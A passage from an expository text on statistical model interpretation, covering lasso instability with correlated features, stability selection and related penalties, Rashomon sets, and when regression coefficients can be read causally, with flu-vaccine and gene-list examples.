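| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| 1.0 | −0.2 | 1.2 | 1.04 |

The lasso penalty rules out dividing a fixed total weight into parts with opposite signs, but it is the same for every other split. The ridge penalty is lowest only when the split is equal.

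Lasso software still has to return one answer, which depends on the algorithm. Coordinate descent, a common choice, adjusts one weight at a time. Starting from zero, it gives $x_1$ the whole weight, and adding $x_2$ would then improve the fit too little to outweigh the penalty. If the bank swaps the columns, the lasso keeps $x_2$ instead.

Real columns are seldom identical, so the lasso usually has a unique answer, but tiny differences can decide it. Take two standardised features with a correlation of $\rho$ with each other and positive correlations $r_1 > r_2$ with the outcome. With a penalty $\lambda$, the weaker feature gets a weight of zero whenever

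$$r_1 - r_2 \ \ge\ (1-\rho)(r_1 - \lambda)$$

Suppose $\rho = 0.95$, $\lambda = 0.3$, and the two features have correlations of 0.52 and 0.50 with the outcome. The right-hand side is then 0.011. The gap between the two correlations is 0.02, which is larger, so the lasso gives the first feature a weight of 0.22 and drops the second.

Sampling error easily produces a gap of that size. If both features have a true correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and the data are normally distributed, the difference between the two sample correlations has a standard error of about 0.027 in a sample of 100. At this penalty, the lasso drops one of the two features in roughly 70% of such samples, and each feature is equally likely to be the one dropped.

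### Two noisy measurements of a hidden quantity

Statisticians had long observed that the lasso tends to keep one feature from a correlated group. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, give what they believe is the first proof. Their model has a latent variable $Z$, which nobody observes, and two proxies for it, which are observed features that stand in for it:

$$y = \beta_Z Z + x_3 + \varepsilon \qquad\quad x_1 = Z + \zeta_1 \qquad\quad x_2 = Z + \zeta_2$$

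The noise terms $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ are equally small. $Z$ and $x_3$ are independent, and $\beta_Z$ is slightly above 1, so $Z$ matters a little more than $x_3$. As an analyst lowers the penalty from a level that excludes every feature, features enter the model one at a time. Faletto and Bien prove that, as the sample grows, the probability that $x_1$ enters first and $x_3$ second approaches one half. By symmetry, the same holds for $x_2$ followed by $x_3$. In large samples, a two-feature lasso model therefore almost always contains $x_3$ and one of the proxies.

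Keeping only one proxy works well for prediction, since the second would add almost nothing. But the choice between $x_1$ and $x_2$ is arbitrary, so it doesn't show a reader which features matter.

The theorem covers a narrow case. Even with the most favourable constants, it requires more than 44,000 observations and noise so small that the two proxies have a correlation of about 0.99. If $\beta_Z$ is too large, both proxies can enter before $x_3$.

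Faletto and Bien also ran a simulation of a more ordinary size, with 200 observations and 100 features. Ten features were proxies, each with a correlation of 0.9 with $Z$. Another ten were "weak signals" that truly influenced the outcome, with coefficients falling from 1 to 0.32, compared with 1.5 for $Z$. The other 80 were noise. Any single proxy explained about 26% of the variance in the outcome, while the strongest weak signal explained 14%. Over 1,000 repetitions, the lasso tended to pick up proxies early and chose among them at random. It often included more than one, so the theorem's selection of a single proxy is an idealisation.

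### The irrepresentable condition

When two proxies are interchangeable, neither is the wrong choice. In other cases, the lasso keeps a feature that has no place in the true model, and more data does not help. Zhao and Yu published a condition in 2006 that rules this out, as did Meinshausen and Bühlmann in the same year. Let $X_S$ contain the columns of the features that truly enter the model and $X_N$ the columns of all the others. Nouraie, Smith and Muller (2025), in *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation*, write the irrepresentable condition as

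$$\left\lVert X_N^\top X_S \,(X_S^\top X_S)^{-1} \right\rVert_\infty < 1$$

Each row of this matrix contains the coefficients from regressing one irrelevant feature on all the relevant ones. The norm is the largest sum of absolute values in any row, so the absolute coefficients in every such regression must add up to less than 1.

The apartment example with bedrooms, bathrooms and total rooms can violate this condition. Suppose price depends only on bedrooms and bathrooms, each with a coefficient of 1. With the same correlations as before, regressing total rooms on the other two gives coefficients of 0.6 and 0.6, which add up to 1.2. Total rooms then has a covariance of 1.2 with price, more than either of the true causes, and enters the lasso first. Its weight is positive at every penalty between 0 and 1.2, even with unlimited data. At $\lambda = 0.1$, for example, the weights are 0.86 for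 bedrooms, 0.86 for bathrooms and 0.07 for total rooms. If the two correlations were 0.4, the sum would be 0.8 and total rooms would never enter.

The condition covers every combination of coefficient signs, so it can fail even when the lasso would choose the right features. If bathrooms lowered the price by as much as bedrooms raised it, their effects on the selection of total rooms would cancel, and the lasso would leave total rooms out.

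An irrelevant feature that is nearly a copy of one relevant feature satisfies the condition, because the sum is then their correlation, which is below 1. With enough data, the lasso can separate the two. In practice, analysts can't check the condition, because they would have to know which features are relevant. And if the relevant quantity is latent, like $Z$, the data table contains no correct set of features.

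### Breast cancer genes and house prices

In 2002, van 't Veer and colleagues published a list of 70 genes whose activity in a breast tumour predicted whether the cancer would spread within five years. Other groups published lists that hardly overlapped with it or with one another. For example, one list of 456 genes shared 17 with a list of 231 from van 't Veer's study. The groups had used different patients and laboratory methods, which might have explained the disagreement.

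Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, removed these differences by using only van 't Veer's data, with 96 patients and 5,852 genes. They repeatedly drew 77 patients, ranked the genes by the correlation between their activity and the outcome, and took the top 70. Two such lists shared 33.7 genes on average, although any two groups had at least 58 patients in common. When they drew patients with replacement to imitate independent groups, the average overlap fell to 12.2 genes. Two random lists would share about one gene, so the ranking does contain information, but most of a list depends on which patients were sampled.

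They give three reasons for this. Many genes are related to the outcome (1,234, if one accepts about 10% false positives). Their correlations with the outcome differ little. These correlations also vary a lot between samples of patients, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 for 77 patients, while the best genes have correlations of 0.3 to 0.5.

Ein-Dor and colleagues kept van 't Veer's training patients and built classifiers from lower-ranked genes, such as numbers 71 to 140. Seven of these lists, the lowest covering ranks 701 to 770, predicted as well as the top 70 genes. They also divided the patients into training and test groups in 1,000 other ways, and more than 70% of these divisions produced at least one alternative list that did as well as the top 70. Each test group had only 19 patients, so modest differences in accuracy could have gone unnoticed.

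They concluded that researchers should not treat the 70 genes as the main candidate targets for new cancer drugs. Several genes with known roles in cancer, such as *CDC25B*, which helps control cell division, ranked in the hundreds.

Defenders of the published lists replied that different genes can reflect the same biological processes. Drier and Domany's *Do Two Machine-Learning Based Prognostic Signatures for Breast Cancer Capture the Same Biological Processes?* examines this claim. If the claim is right, a reader could draw conclusions about a process from a list, but not about the individual genes on it.

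Ein-Dor and colleagues' lists changed because many candidates were almost equally good, a problem for any method that keeps only the best few. They didn't use the lasso, but Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), in *Machine Learning*, tested it on 51,808 owner-occupied homes from the 2011 American Housing Survey. They predicted the logarithm of a home's value from 150 features and 12 indicators of missing data. They chose a penalty that predicted well, divided the homes at random into ten groups of about 5,180, and used that penalty to fit a lasso to each group.

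The ten models kept different sets of features. Because the penalty was fixed, the differences came from the samples alone, and each sample was more than 60 times the size of Ein-Dor's. Mullainathan and Spiess say that choosing the penalty separately for each group would have given similar results.

An analyst cannot detect this from a lasso's accuracy. In a separate test on 41,808 homes not used to train the models, a lasso explained 43.3% of the variance in log value and ordinary regression explained 41.7%. Mullainathan and Spiess recommend adding redundant features, such as a home's region alongside its state, because a penalised model can then predict well with fewer terms. This advice is sensible for prediction but gives the lasso more near-duplicates to choose from. They distinguish prediction, which machine learning does well, from estimating parameters, which many economists want.

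### What a zero coefficient means

The lasso gives a feature a weight of zero when the feature's covariance with the model's errors is no larger than $\lambda$. In the two-feature example, the second feature has a correlation of 0.50 with the outcome, but its covariance with the errors of the one-feature model is $0.50 - 0.95 \times 0.22 = 0.291$, just under the penalty of 0.3.

A zero coefficient therefore depends on the sample, the penalty and the other features the lasso kept. It doesn't show that the feature is unrelated to the outcome, that the lasso would also drop it in another sample, or that it has no influence on the predictions. A lender's formula may omit the applicant's postcode and still give people from different postcodes different scores, if it keeps a closely related feature.

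A zero coefficient is more informative when the features are uncorrelated. A dropped feature's covariance with the model's errors then equals its covariance with the outcome, so the zero means that the feature's marginal association with the outcome in the sample is at most $\lambda$ in absolute value.

### Penalties that keep correlated features together

The elastic net, which Zou and Hastie proposed in 2005, combines the lasso and ridge penalties:

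$$\lambda_1 \sum_j |\beta_j| + \frac{\lambda_2}{2} \sum_j \beta_j^2$$

The first part can still set weights to zero, while the second favours an equal split between similar features. (Researchers also use this penalty on the learned features of neural networks.)

The group lasso, which Yuan and Lin proposed in 2006, requires the analyst to sort the features into groups first. If group $g$ has $p_g$ features, its penalty is

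$$\lambda \sum_g \sqrt{p_g}\,\sqrt{\sum_{j \in g} \beta_j^2}$$

A whole group enters or leaves the model together. This suits columns that belong together, such as the yes-or-no columns that record a home's region.

The table gives the weights for the two features, whose correlations are 0.52 and 0.50 with the outcome and 0.95 with each other. The penalty is 0.3 in each case, and the elastic net splits it equally between its L1 and L2 parts.

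| Method | Weight on feature 1 | Weight on feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Lasso | 0.22 | 0 |
| Ridge | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Elastic net | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Group lasso, both features in one group | 0.11 | 0.10 |

If a second sample reversed the two correlations, the weights would swap. The lasso would keep a different feature in each sample, while the elastic net would keep both and only their order would change. The elastic net would drop the weaker feature only if that feature's correlation with the outcome were at least 0.064 lower than the other's, compared with 0.011 for the lasso.

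The elastic net produces a longer model than the lasso, with smaller individual weights. If the bank had stored the same column ten times, a total weight of 0.8 would become ten weights of 0.08, and a reader who ranked features by weight might overlook the most important quantity in the data. The analyst also has to choose two penalties instead of one. The group lasso requires the analyst to know the groups, and one useful feature brings in all the other members of its group.

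The sparse group lasso adds a penalty on individual features so that some members of a group can drop out. It takes longer to fit and still requires the user to specify the groups. In simulations in *A Stable Lasso* (Nouraie, Zhu and Muller, 2025), it was less stable and less accurate than the paper's own method, even though it was given the correct groups. But only one feature in each group of 200 affected the outcome, which is a hard test for a method designed to keep groups together.

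### Selecting features on many half-samples

Stability selection, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed in 2010, runs the lasso on many random halves of the data and keeps the features that the lasso selects in more than a fraction $\tau$ of the runs.

Stability selection limits false selections. A feature is unlikely if the lasso picks it from a random half-sample with probability at most $\theta$. For a threshold $\tau$ above one half, the expected number of unlikely features that stability selection keeps is at most $\theta/(2\tau - 1)$ times the expected number that a single lasso run on half the data picks. With $\theta = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.75$, stability selection keeps at most a fifth as many on average.

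Correlated features "split the vote", as Shah and Samworth put it. In Faletto and Bien's model with two proxies, the lasso picks each proxy in about half the runs and $x_3$ in nearly all. With a threshold above one half, stability selection may keep $x_3$ and drop both proxies, although either proxy alone would predict better than $x_3$. With ten interchangeable proxies, the share of runs in which the lasso picks a given proxy tends towards a tenth.

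In their simulation with 200 observations, stability selection selected none of the ten proxies. For most model sizes, it predicted worse than the plain lasso but was the most stable method, because it consistently left out the proxies and chose the weak signals in order of strength. A reader who checked only its stability would have trusted a model that left out the most important quantity.

Faletto and Bien propose cluster stability selection, which counts the runs in which the lasso selects at least one member of a cluster of features. The two proxies then count as one cluster, which the lasso selects in nearly every run. The method replaces the cluster with a single feature, which can be a plain average of its members, a weighted average that favors members the lasso picks more often, or the member it picks most often.

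Averaging helps because the noise in different proxies partly cancels. Suppose $Z$ has variance 1 and each proxy has independent noise with variance 0.25. A model with one proxy has a squared error about $\beta_Z^2/5$ higher than a model that could use $Z$ itself. With the average of ten proxies, the extra error is about $\beta_Z^2/41$.

In the simulations, the averaged versions predicted better and were more stable than the version that keeps one member. Faletto and Bien then used 1,000 genetic markers to predict the flowering time of 1,058 lines of thale cress, a small plant. The weighted average gave the best predictions there too, and the averaged versions were the most stable at most model sizes.

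Averaging requires someone to supply or estimate the clusters, and it can hide many features behind a single term. Faletto and Bien count an average as one term when they compare model sizes, and admit that this gives averaging an "unfair advantage". Whether a reader can understand the average depends on what is in it. Most people can follow an average of ten answers to similar survey questions. For the plant data, software formed the clusters by linking any two markers with a correlation above 0.5 in either direction. Two markers can therefore end up in the same cluster because each is linked to a third, even if they are barely correlated with each other.

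### Ranking the features before selection

Two methods from 2025 consistently select the same feature from each correlated group. Both first rank the features with Air-HOLP, a procedure that estimates how much each feature helps predict the outcome while allowing for its correlations with the others.

In *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation*, Nouraie and colleagues put the columns in this order and then use the Gram–Schmidt process to replace each one with the part that the earlier columns don't predict. This is the same calculation as predicting rooms from floor area and keeping the remainder, repeated down the list. Stability selection with the lasso then chooses among the new columns, which are uncorrelated.

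In the two-feature example, the first column stays as it is, and the second becomes a remainder with a correlation of 0.02 with the outcome. The lasso drops it at any penalty above 0.02. If the ranking had put the second feature first, the lasso would have kept only that feature at $\lambda = 0.3$, because the first would have become a remainder with a correlation of 0.14.

Nouraie and colleagues measure stability on a scale where 1 means that every half-sample yields the same features and 0 is the average for random selection. On data about vitamin B2 production in 71 samples of bacteria, with 4,088 genes, stability selection scored about 0.2 before decorrelation and 0.75 after, the level they aim for when choosing the penalty. On data from 120 rats, stability rose from about 0.15 to 0.63.

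Their simulations also show that a selection can be stable and wrong. When they skipped the ranking and decorrelated the columns in an arbitrary order that put the relevant feature of each group last, stability improved, but the accuracy score was zero at every threshold because the method found none of the relevant features.

The second method, the Stable Lasso of Nouraie and colleagues, changes the penalty instead of the columns. It multiplies the penalty on the feature with rank $r$ by $1 - 1/r$, so the top feature has no penalty, the second has half the usual one, and the tenth has 90% of it. In the two-feature example, whichever feature ranks first gets the whole weight.

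In simulations with 100 observations and 1,000 strongly correlated features, the Stable Lasso had a median stability of 0.75 and was more accurate than the ordinary lasso. A variant of the lasso that takes its weights from a first lasso fit was even more stable but very inaccurate. On data from 60 mice with 22,575 genes, the maximum stability was 0.054 with the lasso and 0.85 with the Stable Lasso, which selected two genes. Two earlier studies had each identified one of them.

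Both methods rank the features once, from the full dataset, and apply that ranking to every half-sample. These stability figures therefore leave out the variation that would come from collecting new data and ranking the features again. One of the two mouse genes appeared in 100% of the half-samples, but the method guarantees this for the top-ranked gene because that gene has no penalty. Nouraie and colleagues acknowledge that poor weights can make the method select irrelevant features more consistently.

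Decorrelation also makes the model harder to read. A term for the twentieth column in the ranking represents what is left of that feature after removing everything the first nineteen predict. Nouraie and colleagues describe the decorrelated columns as surrogates for the original features, and say the Stable Lasso has the advantage of selecting the features themselves.

A related 2025 method by Chatterjee, Hastie and Tibshirani aims to keep signs stable by requiring each feature's coefficient to have the same sign it would have in a model with only that feature. This would prevent sign reversals, including sensible ones such as the negative coefficient on body weight in the body-fat model.

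### Reporting all the nearly best models

Every remedy so far produces a single model, but many different models often predict about equally well, as the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out in 2001. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five features out of 30, and many of the resulting regressions may have errors within 1% of the lowest. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Researchers now call the collection of nearly best models a Rashomon set.

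The best linear model on the two correlated features has a squared error of 0.729. Among all linear models whose error is at most 5% higher, the weight on the first feature ranges from −0.15 to 1.07 and the weight on the second from −0.55 to 0.67, so the data don't determine the sign of either weight. The sum of the two weights, however, always lies between 0.33 and 0.72. An analyst can therefore say that the outcome rises when both features rise together, but not which feature is responsible for the rise.

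In 2019, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed summarising such a set of nearly best models by the lowest and highest reliance on each feature among them. A model's reliance on a feature is how much its error grows when the feature's values are shuffled among the cases. In the example, the lowest reliance on each feature is zero, because a model with only the other feature is also within the 5% margin. A high minimum would be much stronger evidence that a feature matters than the feature's presence in one lasso model. More recently, Rudin and co-authors published an algorithm that lists every sparse decision tree that performs nearly as well as the best one.

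This approach has drawbacks too. The 5% margin is a matter of judgement, and a larger margin gives wider ranges. For many kinds of model, nobody can list the whole set. The reader also gets ranges instead of a formula, and a bank still has to choose one model to score its applicants.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin argues for short models on the grounds that when many models are nearly as accurate as the best one, at least one of them is likely to be interpretable. The credit data fit this argument, since a simple set of rules did well even without ExternalRiskEstimate. But if the bank chose its formula from 1,000 of similar accuracy because it was easy to read, its features reflect that preference as well as the data.

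### Stable features are not always meaningful

The lasso, the elastic net, stability selection and the Stable Lasso would all select the same columns if an analyst renamed them x1, x2, x3 and so on. The last three can make a selection more repeatable, but they don't make an opaque feature such as ExternalRiskEstimate easier to understand.

The remedies that also make the selected features more meaningful depend on knowledge that a person supplies. With the group lasso, an analyst can make all the yes-or-no columns for a home's region enter the model together, instead of a scattered few. With cluster stability selection, a researcher who knows that ten questions measure the same attitude can replace one arbitrary question with an average named after that attitude. If software forms the clusters from correlations alone, someone still has to work out what their members have in common. An expert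 can also search a Rashomon set, the collection of nearly best models, for one whose features make sense, though the set may not contain one.

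## When can a coefficient be read as a cause?

A reader may understand every feature in a formula and still not know what would happen if somebody changed one. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, use a definition of cause from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which one variable causes another if setting the first from outside changes the distribution of the second. A coefficient only compares cases as they occurred. Researchers draw causal diagrams, with an arrow from each cause to its effect, to work out when a coefficient matches the effect of changing a feature.

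### Flu vaccination with and without age

In Lipton's flu example, the sign of the association with vaccination depends on whether the features include old age, infancy or immune deficiency. These invented figures for 2,000 people show how that can happen:

| | Vaccinated | Flu among the vaccinated | Unvaccinated | Flu among the unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old people | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
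| Young people | 200 | 4 (2%) | 800 | 32 (4%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 84 (8.4%) | 1,000 | 72 (7.2%) |

The vaccine halves the risk in both age groups, but vaccinated people as a whole catch flu more often than unvaccinated people, because most of them are old. A logistic model with vaccination as its only feature gives it a weight of +0.17, as if the vaccine raised the odds of flu by 18%. If the analyst adds age, the weight becomes −0.80, which corresponds to 55% lower odds.

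The diagram for these data is a triangle, with one arrow from vaccination to flu and two arrows leaving age:

$$\text{vaccination} \leftarrow \text{age} \rightarrow \text{flu}$$

Age is a confounder. It influences both vaccination and flu, and so associates them in a way that has nothing to do with what the vaccine does. If age is the only confounder, the effect of vaccinating everybody follows from the adjustment formula, which *Double Machine Learning and Automated Confounder Selection* (2021) takes from Pearl. It weights the risk in each age group by that group's share of the whole population, instead of its share of the vaccinated:

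$$P(\text{flu} \mid do(\text{vaccine})) = 0.5 \times 10\% + 0.5 \times 2\% = 6\%$$

The same calculation without the vaccine gives 12%. If a health service stopped vaccinating because of the positive weight, cases among these 2,000 people would rise from 156 to 240.

The positive weight is still right for some predictions. An insurer who knows who was vaccinated but not their ages should expect more claims from the vaccinated.

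### Features that make the estimate worse

Adding a feature to a model can make an estimated effect more biased. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2020), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, examine how adding one feature changes the estimated effect in each of 17 small diagrams. The bias shrinks in six, grows in six and stays the same in five.

One way to go wrong is to add a mediator, a variable through which the effect passes:

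$$\text{vaccination} \rightarrow \text{antibodies} \rightarrow \text{flu}$$

Suppose that 75% of vaccinated old people have antibodies, compared with 25% of the unvaccinated, and that the risk of flu is 5% with antibodies and 25% without. These numbers give the 10% and 20% risks in the table. But among people with the same antibody status, the vaccinated and unvaccinated have the same risk. A model that includes antibodies as a feature therefore gives vaccination a weight of zero, although the vaccine halves the risk.

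A collider is a variable that two others influence, so that two arrows meet at it:

$$\text{vaccination} \rightarrow \text{doctor's visit} \leftarrow \text{flu}$$

Suppose a vaccine has no effect on flu, so 100 of 1,000 vaccinated people and 100 of 1,000 unvaccinated people catch it. Everyone with flu sees a doctor. So do 180 of the vaccinated people without flu, mostly because of side effects, and 45 of the unvaccinated people without flu. Among those who saw a doctor, 36% of the vaccinated have flu, against 69% of the unvaccinated. The vaccine looks protective because side effects lead many vaccinated people without flu to see a doctor, which lowers the flu rate among vaccinated patients. Leaving doctor visits out of the model gives the right answer, 10% in both groups.

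Excluding features that come after the vaccination, such as antibodies and doctor's visits, does not always prevent bias. Suppose that anxious people go for more check-ups and get vaccinated more often, and that people with weak lungs go for more check-ups and catch more flu. The number of check-ups before the vaccination is then a collider, and adjusting for it links vaccination to flu through anxiety and weak lungs. *On the definition of a confounder* (2013) uses this structure, known as M-bias, to show that a variable can be associated with both the treatment and the outcome without being a confounder.

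Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, argue that M-bias is seldom a serious concern, because in linear models it tends to be small next to ordinary confounding. The two-feature formula supports this. If the variables are standardised, every arrow has a strength of 0.5 and the treatment has no effect, then adjusting for the collider gives the treatment a coefficient of −0.07. Leaving out a confounder with two arrows of the same strength gives it +0.25. Ding and Miratrix conclude that adjusting is generally the better choice, but their advice covers only features that precede the treatment, not antibodies or doctor's visits.

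### The Table 2 fallacy

Even when one coefficient in a model estimates an effect, the others usually estimate something else. In a linear version of the flu model with both features, the coefficient on vaccination is −6 percentage points, which is the vaccine's average effect. The coefficient on old age is +12 points, which is the difference in flu rates between old and young people with the same vaccination status. The overall difference between old and young people is only 8.4 points (12% against 3.6%), because old people are more likely to be vaccinated.

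Westreich and Greenland (2013) named the mistake in *The Table 2 Fallacy*. In medical papers, Table 1 usually describes the participants, and Table 2 often lists the coefficients of every variable in one regression. This layout encourages readers to interpret all the coefficients in the same way. Their example is a logistic model of stroke with HIV infection, smoking and age as features. In their diagram, age influences smoking, HIV and stroke; smoking influences HIV and stroke; and HIV influences stroke.

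| Feature | What its coefficient estimates | If an unmeasured factor affects both smoking and stroke | Features a model needs to estimate its total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | Total effect on stroke | Still the total effect | HIV, smoking, age |
| Smoking | Effect that does not pass through HIV | Biased by the unmeasured factor | Smoking, age and any such factor |
| Age | Effect that does not pass through smoking or HIV | Biased, because smoking is now a collider | Age |

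The unmeasured factor doesn't affect the HIV coefficient because it is connected to HIV only through smoking, which the model includes. An analyst can therefore get the HIV estimate right and still report wrong estimates for smoking and age. The age coefficient is also odd because it describes people who grow older while their smoking and HIV status stay fixed, which Westreich and Greenland call infeasible, and unethical in the case of smokers.

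They suggest reporting only the main effect, or fitting a separate model for each variable of interest. They would also allow the other coefficients in the table if the text explains that these are direct effects, since researchers without data on smoking can use its direct effect to judge how far off their own results might be. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, goes further and says that coefficients on adjustment variables are not worth reporting.

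When features overlap, the fallacy also hides what they have in common. *Interpreting mutual adjustment for multiple indicators of socioeconomic position* considers models that include several measures of social position, such as income, education and occupation. As with floor area and rooms, each coefficient covers only what is distinctive about its own measure, so none represents the part they share. Adding up the separate effects therefore assumes that the shared part has no effect.

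The problem is worse for a short predictive model than for a medical study. In Westreich and Greenland's example, the researcher chose smoking and age to help estimate the effect of HIV. The lasso has no main variable, and it doesn't select any feature to make another feature's coefficient causal.

### Weichwald's rules

Weichwald and colleagues worked out which causal conclusions follow from a model of brain activity. They separate experiments that randomise a stimulus, such as an instruction to move, and then record the brain, from those that record the brain first and then observe a response. They also separate testing whether a feature is associated with the stimulus or response on its own from testing whether it adds information once all the other features are known. A feature's weight in a predictive model is relevant to the second test.

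| Associated on its own? | Adds to the other features? | Randomised stimulus came first | Response came afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Effect of the stimulus | Possibly a cause |
| Yes | No | Indirect effect | Not a direct cause |
| No | Yes | Not an effect, but useful context | Not a cause, but useful context |
| No | No | Neither an effect nor context | Neither a cause nor context |
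| Not tested | Yes | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Not tested | No | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |

(The features that give "context" without any association of their own are the suppressors of the earlier section.)

The last two rows apply to someone who has only the formula. Credit and medical models are closest to the last column, since their features usually precede the outcome. There, a feature with zero weight may still be a cause, because it can act entirely through another feature, as the vaccine does through antibodies. A nonzero weight doesn't show that a feature is a cause either. Suppose a hidden infection raises a patient's temperature and also leads to complications, and a hot drink raises the thermometer reading. A good model gives the reading a positive weight and the drink a negative one, to correct for its effect on the reading, though neither affects complications.

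The rules are more useful when the analyst runs both tests. Weichwald and colleagues recorded brain rhythms while volunteers were told to rest or to plan a reaching movement, and analysed six components of the recordings from 17 people. All six varied with the instruction, so all were effects of it, but only two added information about the instruction beyond what the other five gave. The other four must therefore be indirect effects, and at least one of the two must be direct. The predictive model alone would have shown only that at least one of the six was an effect. For linear models, the activation patterns described earlier can supply the missing test if the variables are jointly normal.

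These conclusions depend on treating a lack of evidence that a component matters as evidence that it doesn't. The researchers counted a component as irrelevant if its p-value was above 0.10. One of the four had a p-value of 0.126, so more data might have changed its classification.

The rules also assume that effects don't cancel exactly. If 750 of the old people and 250 of the young had been vaccinated, with the same risks as before, 8% of both the vaccinated and the unvaccinated would have caught flu. The vaccine would seem to have no association with flu, and anyone applying the rules would wrongly conclude that it is not a cause. Weichwald and colleagues consider exact cancellation unlikely unless something in nature favours it. But doctors have a reason to vaccinate the people at highest risk, and in a small sample a near-cancellation looks the same as an exact one. Nickerson and Brown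 show the same pattern in the statistician Edward Simpson's own example, where half of the treated and half of the untreated patients died, and treatment is associated with whether patients survived only once the analysis includes sex.

### When a coefficient does estimate an effect

A coefficient estimates the total effect of its feature on the outcome if several conditions hold:

- The other features block every back-door path, meaning every connection between the feature and the outcome that begins with an arrow into the feature. In the flu example, the only such path runs through age.
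- None of the other features is an effect of the feature in question or of the outcome. This is slightly stricter than necessary, since Cinelli and colleagues show that some later variables are harmless.
- The form of the model is right. A single coefficient assumes the same effect for everyone, but the vaccine prevents 10 cases per 100 old people and 2 per 100 young people. The −6 is an average that describes neither group.
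- Comparable cases exist. If every old person had been vaccinated, the model would have to guess the risk of unvaccinated old people from the young.

The estimate also needs enough data to separate correlated features.

A randomized experiment removes the back-door paths. If a coin toss had decided who got the vaccine, about 500 people in each age group would have had it, and the risks would have been 6% for the vaccinated and 12% for the rest. A model with vaccination as its only feature would then have given the right effect. A one-term model can therefore support a causal conclusion, but only because of how the data were produced.

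Without an experiment, anyone who reads a coefficient as a cause has to defend a causal diagram, and Cinelli and colleagues call such structural knowledge "indispensable". Data can rule out some diagrams, but as Lipton notes, an unobserved cause of both the feature and the outcome is always possible.

Opaque features make it impossible to read a coefficient as a cause, because nobody can tell whether a column called X_114 is a confounder, a mediator or a collider without knowing what it records and when. Engineered features can also play two roles at once. Suppose an analyst estimating a vaccine's effect uses principal components, and one component is the sum of standardised age, a confounder, and antibody level, a mediator. Omitting the component leaves the confounding by age in place, while including it removes some of the vaccine's real effect. To adjust correctly, the analyst has to separate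 age from antibody level.

### Why accuracy doesn't check these conditions

Analysts usually choose the penalty in a lasso by testing predictions on held-out cases from the same population. In the flu data, old people get vaccinated more often in the held-out cases too, so the confounding helps prediction there as it did in training. Models of pneumonia deaths in which asthma lowered the predicted risk passed such tests for a similar reason.

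Accuracy can also fail to distinguish very different formulas. Nobody in the flu example has a risk above 20%, so a model that predicts the more likely outcome predicts "no flu" for everyone and is right 92.2% of the time, whether vaccination has a positive weight, a negative weight or none. Squared error is only slightly more sensitive, since age alone explains 2.5% of the variance in who catches flu, and age and vaccination together explain 3.3%. With both features standardised, the lasso keeps only age for penalties between 0.012 and 0.042, so a reader might conclude that vaccination doesn't matter.

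*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes four senses in which a feature can be irrelevant. The fitted function may not use it, it may have no statistical association with the outcome, removing it may not increase the best achievable error, or intervening on it may change nothing. In the age-only lasso model, vaccination is irrelevant only in the first sense. The paper gives conditions under which the four senses agree and counterexamples in which they differ.

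Selecting features by how well they predict also tends to pick the wrong ones for causal purposes. A doctor's visit predicts flu better than age does, so the lasso will include it even though it is a collider. The lasso also drops confounders that add little to the prediction. Suppose a treatment has no effect, and a confounder has a correlation of 0.8 with the treatment and a true coefficient of 0.25 (all standardised). If the analyst forces the treatment into the model and penalises only the confounder, any penalty above 0.09 removes the confounder. Removing it reduces the share of the outcome's variance that the model explains by only 2.3 percentage points, but gives the ineffective treatment a coefficient of 0.2.

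*Inference on Treatment Effects After Selection Amongst High-Dimensional Controls* (2012) proposes a remedy called double selection. The analyst runs one lasso to predict the outcome from the possible confounders and another to predict the treatment from them, then fits an ordinary regression of the outcome on the treatment and every feature that either lasso kept. In the example, the confounder has a correlation of 0.8 with the treatment, so the second lasso would easily select it. In the paper's simulations, selecting on the outcome alone essentially failed by comparison.

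*Omitted variable bias of Lasso-based inference methods* (2019) found in simulations that double selection can still leave substantial bias when both lassos miss relevant confounders. Double selection also doesn't distinguish mediators from confounders, so the lasso for the treatment would readily select a mediator such as antibodies. And it yields a causal estimate for one chosen feature, not a short formula in which every coefficient is causal.

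In *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support*, Zapata Gonzalez (2026) shows that a formula can predict accurately and still be badly wrong about the effect of an intervention. In a simulated factory, batch size influences both the number of workers and energy use, but the number of workers has no effect on energy use. Software that searches for compact equations found a formula for energy use based on productivity and the number of workers. On 8,000 new batches, its error was 0.75% of actual energy use. When Zapata Gonzalez set every batch to 300 units, the error rose to 42%, because batch size wasn't in the formula and changing it could not change the prediction.

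A neural network trained on all the features did equally badly, with an error of 42%, while a random forest, which averages many decision trees, had an error of 8.7%. So the short formula was no better protected against confounding than a black box, and a reader could have concluded from it that cutting staff saves energy.

When Zapata Gonzalez restricted the equation search to the true causes of each variable, the error was 0.14% on new batches and 0.34% after the change in batch size. This comparison favors the causal models, because they had the correct diagram and the other models used outdated values for the features that batch size influences. On four benchmark datasets, the causal models' advantage was much smaller. Their typical error after an intervention was 104–109%, compared with 112–116% for the others, so the predictions weren't usable even with the correct diagram.

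## What did the pneumonia models learn about asthma?

A University of Pittsburgh project in the 1990s produced pneumonia models that passed their accuracy tests while counting asthma as a good sign. The project aimed to cut costs by identifying patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the ideal model as one that uses a few key findings and that a physician could work out on paper.

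### The asthma rule

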